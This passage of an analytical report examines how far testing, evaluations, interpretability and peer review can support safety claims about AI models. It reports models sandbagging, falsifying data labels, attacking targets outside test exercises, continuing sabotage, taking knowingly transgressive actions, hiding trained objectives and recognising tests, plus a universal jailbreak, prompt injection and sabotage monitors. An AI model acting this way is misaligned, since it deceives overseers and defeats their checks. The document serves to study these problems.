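The differences are far too large to be due to chance. The injury comparison depends on an estimate of how many crashes human drivers fail to report, but Waymo did not adjust the other two rows for underreporting, though doing so would probably have widened the gap. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis.

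A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also supports the result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million miles of driving up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies do not have to report. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

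Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to make one. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance, so a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

The totals also combine all of Waymo's software releases, so they are weak evidence about the newest one. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes through March, after about 220 million miles. If its injury-crash rate had doubled over the next three months, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only to about 79%. Waymo pools the releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes to compare.

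The comparison does not include freeways, so Waymo's excellent record on city streets, though accurate, does not apply to them. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* that the company then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including three outside California.

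Waymo could collect most of this evidence only by carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had predicted that developers would not be able to prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot schemes, and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence came in.

### Why the bound is weaker for AI models

The 3/n bound assumes that trials are independent, that the tests resemble real use and that the system does not change. Waymo can approximately meet these conditions on familiar streets, but developers of frontier AI usually cannot.

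Test conversations that are too alike are not independent. Suppose a tester writes 50 templates and uses a computer to generate 200 variations of each. If all the variations of a template tend to succeed or fail together, the 10,000 conversations may provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 6% instead of 0.03%.

Tests resemble use only if testers ask each kind of question about as often as users will. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability in one setting does not predict its reliability in another. People use AI models for almost everything, so testers cannot sample from a well-defined range of uses. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in ordinary use.

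Attackers make rare failures more likely by searching for them. Suppose one in 100,000 prompts generated by an attacker's software would defeat a model's safeguards. Testers who try 10,000 such prompts have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. By the same formula that gives the 3/n bound, an attacker who tries 300,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse or publish that prompt, so the original rate of one in 100,000 no longer matters much.

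Updates break the remaining assumption, because strictly speaking each change to a model or its safeguards resets n to zero. Heavy use can rebuild the record quickly, since a model used a billion times a week reaches three billion uses in three weeks. But those uses count as trials without failure only if someone would have noticed a failure. Car crashes are hard to miss, but Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its classifier.

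At a hypothetical price of one cent per conversation, three billion test conversations would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. The developer would also need realistic conversations and a reliable way to judge the answers, which may be harder to get. If an automated judge misses a certain kind of dangerous answer, running more tests with the same judge will not reveal it.

### Service experience and cautious design

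Fatal crashes per flight became rarer in commercial aviation even as airliners came to depend on far more software. Butler and Finelli had thought that disasters were almost certain to become more frequent unless engineers changed how they designed and verified life-critical systems. If nobody could prove the software reliable enough, something else must explain its success.

John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, accepts in his book *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests and calculations cannot establish the extreme reliability that aviation regulators require. Even a physical test depends on judgement about what it represents. For example, engine makers fire dead birds into running engines, and engineers have to decide which birds, and how many, are a fair substitute for a real flock.

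Downer attributes aviation's safety mainly to long service experience and restraint in design. Airlines fly large fleets of similar aircraft for decades, investigators study the crashes, and manufacturers change proven designs slowly enough for the lessons to remain relevant. In 1988, part of the roof of an Aloha Airlines 737 tore off in flight. Engineers had expected the structure to contain any tear, but many small fatigue cracks had joined together. Downer calls this a rational accident because the engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be false. He thinks such accidents are unavoidable in complex technology, and that aviation became safe by learning from many of them. Nuclear power uses similar formal methods but has far fewer reactors to learn from, so he considers its safety claims much less credible.

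Downer's explanation is persuasive, but it may give formal assessment too little credit. Many certification rules exist because of earlier crashes, so checking a design against them is one way of applying experience. Nobody can compare modern aviation with a version that had the same experience but no certification. The A320 also fits his explanation poorly, because its computerised controls were a large change for an airliner and its long-term safety record has been good. A defender could answer that Airbus kept a mechanical backup for some of the controls, and that Concorde had already used electronic controls.

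The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious difficulty for Downer's account, because Boeing was modifying a proven design, as that account would recommend. Building on a proven design is good evidence of safety only if engineers understand how the parts interact. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that a small change may place new demands on a part that nobody thought to re-examine. Even a cautious change therefore needs someone to check what it affects.

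Downer thinks service experience and restraint in design made aviation safe. AI developers have plenty of service experience but show little restraint in design. Slower change would make past experience more informative, though it would also delay improvements, including those that make models safer.

### Questions that science cannot answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called this kind of problem trans-scientific in his essay *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), meaning that it can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer it. One of his examples was whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations. Extrapolating from higher doses, he expected 150 millirems to raise the mutation rate in mice by 0.5%. Researchers would need about eight billion mice to confirm this directly with 95% confidence. Another example was the chance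 of a catastrophic reactor accident, because it would be impractical to build a thousand reactors and run them for 10,000 years to measure it.

Weinberg thought scientists should say clearly where their knowledge ends. He argued that the public has a legitimate part in decisions beyond that point, because experts are no longer reporting a scientific result. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view of software that nobody can fully validate. They thought society might reasonably accept a less demanding requirement, at least early in a system's life, but should do so openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk.

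The boundary is not fixed, because a better theory or an indirect measurement may answer a question that direct experiment cannot. A company could also use Weinberg's label as an excuse for not investigating. Ordinary testing can answer many questions about AI, such as how often a model gives wrong advice about common medicines. But Buhl and colleagues imagine a claim that the yearly risk of a disaster is below one in ten million. Confirming that by observation alone would mean watching the same system, in the same conditions, for about 30 million years.

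## Do AI evaluations establish what developers claim?

Developers base safety claims about AI models on tests that take days or weeks. Suppose a model does badly on a written virology exam, and its developer concludes that it could not help an amateur make a dangerous virus. This conclusion follows only if the exam measures what an amateur would need, the testers got the model's best work, the model did not behave differently because it recognised the exam, and the version on sale is the one that was tested. If the next model gets nearly every answer right, the exam can no longer support the claim. Each of these assumptions has caused problems since 2025, sometimes when the score was accurate.

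### Does the test measure the danger?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. By 2025, frontier models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but those results did not establish whether the models could help a beginner in a real laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers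 switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The written tests had made the models look more useful to beginners than they were. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they can usually recognise a bad answer. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills like handling cells more easily from a demonstration than from text.

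The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated the AI group's success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

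Tests of behaviour can have the same weakness. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Claude Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The drop is still evidence of how the two models compare in that simulation.

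### Did the testers get the model's best work?

A developer who claims that a model cannot do something has to rule out the possibility that it scored low because people used it poorly. The biology trial measured what beginners got out of the models after four hours of training. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although a photograph of a struggling cell culture might have been useful. More practised users might have got more out of the models, though the participants who used them most were no more successful at growing cells than the others.

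The problem is harder if a model performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game between two teams of researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other team had to work out which two. Using transcripts, prompts and some readings of the models' internal activity, it classified only one of the five models correctly. When the rules also let it train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each.

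The auditors were much better at restoring the hidden ability than at detecting that a model was hiding it. Changing the prompts did not reliably restore it, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought both underperforming models back to their full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to detect hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance may be easier to undo when researchers have deliberately trained it into a model than when it arises by itself. Even so, a claim that a model cannot do a task is much stronger if the model still fails after testers train it on that task, which they cannot do if they can only send prompts.

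### Is the test still hard enough?

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. In 2026, saturation confused public comparisons of the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The two models looked similar because many of the tests were close to saturated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

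A score near the top of a safeguard test is good news, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose by less than four percentage points, from 96.23% to 99.79%, but the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On a related test Astra scored 99.99%, and OpenAI has dropped two older tests because recent models score at or near the maximum. Measuring any further improvement will require harder attacks or many more of them.

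Saturation is a bigger problem for claims that a model can't do something. If a model fails a test of dangerous skills, the developer has some reason to think it lacks those skills. Once a model passes, the developer needs a harder test or a different kind of argument. This is why Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff for Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, Mowshowitz argued that the model's abilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal test procedures. Developers can write harder tests, but these usually take longer to run and mark, and a new model may saturate them within months.

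### Did the model know it was a test?

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to examine a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, one of six test environments, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like a large improvement, and 10,000 runs were enough to measure Astra's rate fairly precisely.

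Apollo nevertheless judged that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because the testing period was short and Astra often showed awareness of being tested. This awareness appeared in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. More runs would not have helped, because the model might have recognised those as tests too.

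Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. AISI noted that the results are much weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake. But models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions. Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had already led Anthropic to raise its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August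 2026 risk report.

Other assessors have given similar warnings. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the alignment tests (*Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review*, 2026). UK AISI tested whether models acting as researchers at an AI company would continue an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about all these figures, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

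A model's awareness of being tested is hard to measure well enough to correct for. Most published figures count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, which misses any awareness it doesn't write down. Anthropic said in June 2026 that awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". Opus 4.6 had earlier improved on the usual measure, but Anthropic called that result confounded, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of awareness in openly available models and found them only weakly correlated, so a model can score high on one and low on another. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that a model may think about a test in different ways that affect its behaviour differently, so a lower overall rate of awareness does not necessarily make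 the test more trustworthy.

### Is it still the same system?

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI spent six hours attacking its safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a technique for bypassing them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not verify the final configuration. AISI had tested an earlier version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statements about the version it released.

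Testers may also examine too early a version of a model. Some of the results that made Mythos Preview look no better than GPT-5.5 came from an internal checkpoint. The later version was much stronger than this checkpoint, which Epoch AI says was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability.

The biology trial had a slower version of the same problem. Hong and colleagues began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available to participants in the seventh week, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, the same month Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.6. This unusually careful experiment took almost eight months from first session to publication, and by then developers had replaced the models it tested. Its general lesson, that written tests can overstate practical help, may well still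 hold. Its estimate of how much AI helps describes only those older models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

A faster study would probably have been worse, because growing cells takes weeks no matter how quickly the models change. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would not produce evidence sooner, but readers would know when the evidence was no longer valid.

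### Can good behaviour prove that something is absent?

Developers could repair many of these faults with better tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that for some claims no behavioural test will be good enough. Their argument has four steps:

1. Laws and other frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain dangerous properties, such as a hidden objective.
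2. Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, record only what a model does.
3. A model that hides a property throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. The record therefore cannot show which of the two models the testers have.

Bayes' rule makes the third step more exact:

odds of a hidden objective after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record if there is one) ÷ P(clean record if there is none)

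If a model with a hidden objective conceals it perfectly, a clean record is certain whether or not the model has such an objective, so the record does not change the odds that it does.

The argument is weaker if the model sometimes reveals its hidden objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 10% belief that a model has such an objective, and that each test independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. A model with the objective would pass 500 tests without exposing it with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so after 500 clean results the observer's belief should fall to about 0.07%. But if the same clue lets the model recognise all 500 as tests, the last 499 add almost no evidence.

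A clean record is therefore weaker evidence if the model is better at concealing problems, so testers have to assess that ability separately. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 made a separate claim that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. It based this claim partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, which is a reasonable argument for a weak model but will become less convincing as models improve. OpenAI accepted a related limit in September 2026, when it revised the Astra system card to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

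Seth and Sankarapu call assurance fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence offered does not support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. Anthropic's February claim about automated research is fragile on both counts, since outsiders could not repeat the staff survey and its 16 opinions are weak evidence for a claim about global catastrophe.

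#### Levels of access

Their other main term, the audit gap, means the difference between the access that a rule's evidence assumes and the access that independent assessors can get. They describe access in levels:

| Level | What the assessor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box, or behavioural | The model's replies to prompts |
| Outside-the-box | Documents as well, such as summaries of the training data |
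| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal activity, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on secure computers |
| White-box | All the weights, the training data and the training process |

A fifth level covers inspection by a state with special legal powers, and they apply it only to China.

Seth and Sankarapu then colour-coded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Green means that assessors already have the access they need, amber that special arrangements could close the gap, and red that the necessary access is not widely used. Three were red, sixteen amber, one part green and part amber, and one had no colour.

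This coding depends heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text and used secondary sources for the rest. Their discussion mentions four red rows, but their table contains three. They coded a strategy from the United Arab Emirates amber even though it has no access level to compare.

The oddest rating is for SB-53, a 2025 California law that requires developers to report on catastrophic risks. SB-53 is rated red and Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act is rated amber, although both have the same access code, black-box plus documents. Seth and Sankarapu justify the red rating by arguing that nobody could verify the absence of hidden objectives with such access. If so, the same reasoning should apply to Article 55. They also infer that SB-53 requires hidden objectives to be absent, because the reports would otherwise mean little. But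 a reader could reasonably take the law to require only an honest account of what the developer did.

Seth and Sankarapu tested their coding by changing the five most debatable amber rows, and still found that no framework asks only for things that outsiders can check. This offers limited reassurance, because anyone who accepts that black-box tests cannot prove absence, and reads the frameworks as asking for such proof, will find a gap almost everywhere. The coding is best read as an illustration of their argument, not as independent evidence for it. They admit that the exercise is partly normative, and that some regulators may deliberately ask for good procedures because the outcome cannot be proved.

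### What can assessors learn from inside a model?

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, can sometimes answer a question that behaviour leaves open. For example, when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, an observer could have attributed them to a mistake, but Anthropic's analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

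A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Even that accuracy may not be enough if deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

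In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and to avoid revealing that it did so. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and several found it.

The game is good evidence for giving auditors more access, whatever tools they use. Seth and Sankarapu present it as a success for interpretability tools, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success in the game relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. That team's failure therefore cannot show that interpretability made the difference.

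In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts and did not examine the tested model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that did examine internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made almost no difference on another, and one of these tools made the agent worse overall.

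The investigating agent was one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might do better. But every model in the set concealed something, so the experiment could not measure false accusations. These were a serious problem in the sandbagging game, where the auditors at first flagged all three honest models.

Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because they can represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have tried to separate the concepts with sparse autoencoders, but in several studies that Seth and Sankarapu cite, these did no better than simple probes or even random baselines. A probe for deception learns from examples that researchers already have, so it may miss other kinds of deception. If developers had to pass a probe test, they could also train a model to produce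 the right internal pattern without making it any safer.

The size of models and the secrecy of developers add practical obstacles. Seth and Sankarapu propose that assessors check internal evidence on secure computers, so that the developer's weights stay private. They think simple checks are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but a full analysis is not feasible for models with more than 405 billion. They want a voluntary trial in which several kinds of internal evidence must agree. If the trial fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

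### What do evaluations establish well?

Behavioural tests are good at showing that a model can do something. When AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, it proved that those safeguards could fail, whatever the model's hidden properties. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "Critical", and added protections before release. A model's success on a test can mislead if the answers leaked into its training data or the marking was wrong, but another tester can check for both.

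Tests can also support a negative claim if it is narrow enough. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for limits on bias and for robustness against specified inputs. They name Singapore's AI Verify, a public testing toolkit, as the best example of a scheme mostly limited to claims that such tests can support.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is a more ambitious example. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write the next step, and counted the steps that an automated monitor flagged as seriously misaligned. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI asked another model to tell Astra's simulated runs from the originals. That model mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The difference in flags between Astra and Sol remained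 when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed signs of recognising a test.

OpenAI summarised its alignment results by calling Astra "better aligned". In *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, Mowshowitz objected that nobody can infer this from everyday tasks, and that a company that means "better on the evals" should say so. He is right about the wording, but the data support the narrower claim that Astra triggers serious flags about half as often as Sol on the kind of coding work OpenAI's staff do.

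Testers can also examine the safeguards around a model instead of its objectives, by instructing the model to defeat them. If its best attempt fails, the safeguards should hold against a similar attempt whether or not the model has a hidden objective. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in a simulated copy of the company's systems, a specialised monitor that could see everything the model did caught almost every attempt. The monitoring system the company uses in practice sometimes gave an attempt too low a priority to alert the security team immediately.

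Such a test still depends on elicitation, because the model must really be trying. Seth and Sankarapu add that it answers a different question from the one in many laws, which is about the model itself. But a company deciding whether to let Astra work on its own code may find it more useful to know how reliable the monitor is.

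## Does peer review test safety claims about AI?

Most safety claims about AI never go through peer review. If developers submitted the test results behind these claims to a journal or conference, reviewers could look for saturated benchmarks, weak elicitation and other common faults, but they would struggle to settle whether the claims are true.

### What a reviewer does

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences. At least three reviewers usually score each paper and write comments. The authors reply, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends a decision. Reviewers work from the finished paper and seldom rerun its experiments. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers at ICML 2026, one of the largest conferences, had to read the body of each paper but could skip the appendices. Authors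 often put the details of how they ran a test in an appendix. The 2021 review form at NeurIPS, another leading conference, let reviewers call themselves "fairly confident" in a verdict without having checked the mathematics carefully.

Reviewers can miss serious errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

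Reviewers have one advantage over many assessors of AI because authors do not pay or choose them. Conferences also hide reviewers' names so that they can criticise freely. This protection failed at ICLR 2026, another large conference, when someone exploited a weakness in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. ICLR then received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and reset all scores to their values before the discussion began.

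Rejection by a conference has little effect elsewhere. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues, and reviewers cannot take a model off the market.

### The same paper before two committees

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees to see how often the committees would agree. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with more papers, without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compare the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

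| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two sets of reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and each accepted about 22.7% of them. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 35.1% of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less often, but they agreed to accept only 99 papers and split on 203. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if NeurIPS had run the process again.

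Much of this disagreement was about taste. A conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions has to choose among many competent papers. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in the 2014 recommendations to subjective opinion (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). When the 2021 organisers asked senior members of the split committees what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and the committees had not really disagreed. Such differences would matter less for a safety claim, because reviewers would not be ranking it against other work.

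Other disagreements would matter a great deal, such as when one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. If reviewers are that inconsistent in noticing possible harms, a safety claim that passes one committee could easily fail at another.

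Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become noisier between 2014 and 2021, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. That is somewhat encouraging, but the 2021 experiment took place before reviewers had ChatGPT.

### More papers, and reviews written by AI

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a broader AI conference, received nearly 29,000 for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. ICLR had 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. For 2027 it had about 60,000, according to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026). Most reviewers are unpaid, and many are students or early in their careers. ICML now requires qualified authors to review other people's papers.

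Many of these reviewers use AI for some of the work. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The company has an interest in finding AI text, but its newer detector falsely flagged only about one in 1,000 reviews from 2022, before AI writing tools were common. That error rate is far too low to explain the later result.

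In a 2026 experiment, ICML banned some reviewers from using AI and let others use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted that they had used AI anyway. Pangram's software classified only 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the PDFs that would make an AI model include two telltale phrases in its reply if a reviewer uploaded the file. They caught 398 reviewers who had submitted their own papers to the conference, and rejected all 497 of those papers.

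The policy made almost no difference to ICML's acceptance rate. Of the papers whose authors allowed AI use, ICML accepted 27.0% of those it randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of the rest. But reviewers in both groups used AI, so this is weak evidence about the effect of AI itself. Kim and colleagues also asked area chairs to rate the quality of the reviews, but these ratings don't establish whether the reviews were correct.

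AI may be better than people at some of this work. In the experiment with the inserted flaw, GPT-4, by now a very old model, could find certain flaws. Google has since offered authors an AI tool that comments on their papers before they submit them. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among ICML authors with theoretical results who answered a survey, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Google staff helped write that announcement, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer, but authors have little reason to invent gaps in their own proofs.

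Better reading would help reviewers catch a bad argument or a miscalculated average, but not a test that went badly and that the developer left out, because an AI reviewer sees the same document as a human one.

### What reviewers let through

The tests that developers use to support safety claims often come from academic research, or resemble tests that do. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how good those tests are. The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024. They used keywords and an AI model to narrow the set to 445 papers, which 29 experts then assessed. Each paper had passed peer review and introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

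Only 16.0% of these papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Suppose one model gets 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions and another gets 76%. If the two results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +12 percentage points. A reader who sees only the two scores would probably not guess that the lower-scoring model may well be the better one.

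Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. This was a particular problem for alignment benchmarks, which often try to measure concepts such as "harmlessness" that researchers define differently. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused questions from exams or older benchmarks, which can mislead in ways that are hard to spot. For example, students sit the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its questions use convenient numbers. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

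These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts assessing the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also did not look at rejected papers, and reviewers may have kept out much worse work. A benchmark can be useful without a statistical test, because a 30-point difference on thousands of questions is clear without one.

Safety claims often depend on small differences, such as the gap between Opus 4.6's score on an internal research test and Anthropic's limit for that test. A gap that small means little unless the reader knows how much the score varies from run to run. Reviewers at the main conferences have mostly not required papers to report this variation, so they probably wouldn't require it in a system card either.

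### Claims that never reach a reviewer

System cards and risk reports tend to look like scientific papers, but they frequently omit basic details of method, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. No editor chooses reviewers for these documents or can delay publication until the developer fixes a mistake.

Even a developer willing to submit its safety claims to peer review would find the timing awkward. ICML 2026 took 92 days from its paper deadline to its decisions, and by then Anthropic might have replaced a risk report with a new one.

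Nobody appears to have counted how much of the evidence in these documents is later published in a journal or at a conference. General methods, such as a new benchmark or a technique for finding hidden objectives, are the most likely to be published. Conferences select results that interest other researchers, and a finding that one model falls below one company's threshold is unlikely to qualify. For example, Anthropic's survey of 16 staff was very important to its claim about Opus 4.6, but it would make a poor conference paper.

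Review of a method may also not cover how a developer uses it. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it converted ProtocolQA, a published set of questions about laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, and was probably an improvement. But anything earlier readers had established about ProtocolQA applied to the multiple-choice version.

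Academics who doubt a result usually cannot repeat the experiment. They may be able to buy access to the finished model, but not to the version without safeguards, the checkpoints saved during training or the company's private tests.

### What better reporting could repair

McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM standard in August 2025 to make developers' reports easier to judge. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, though most of it would apply to other risks.

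| Part | Examples of what a developer would report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger in question, and any score that would rule it in or out |
| Construction and scoring | The number of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how far markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and how testers drew out its ability |
| The model's performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
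| Comparison with people | Who they were and how well they did, or why there was no comparison |
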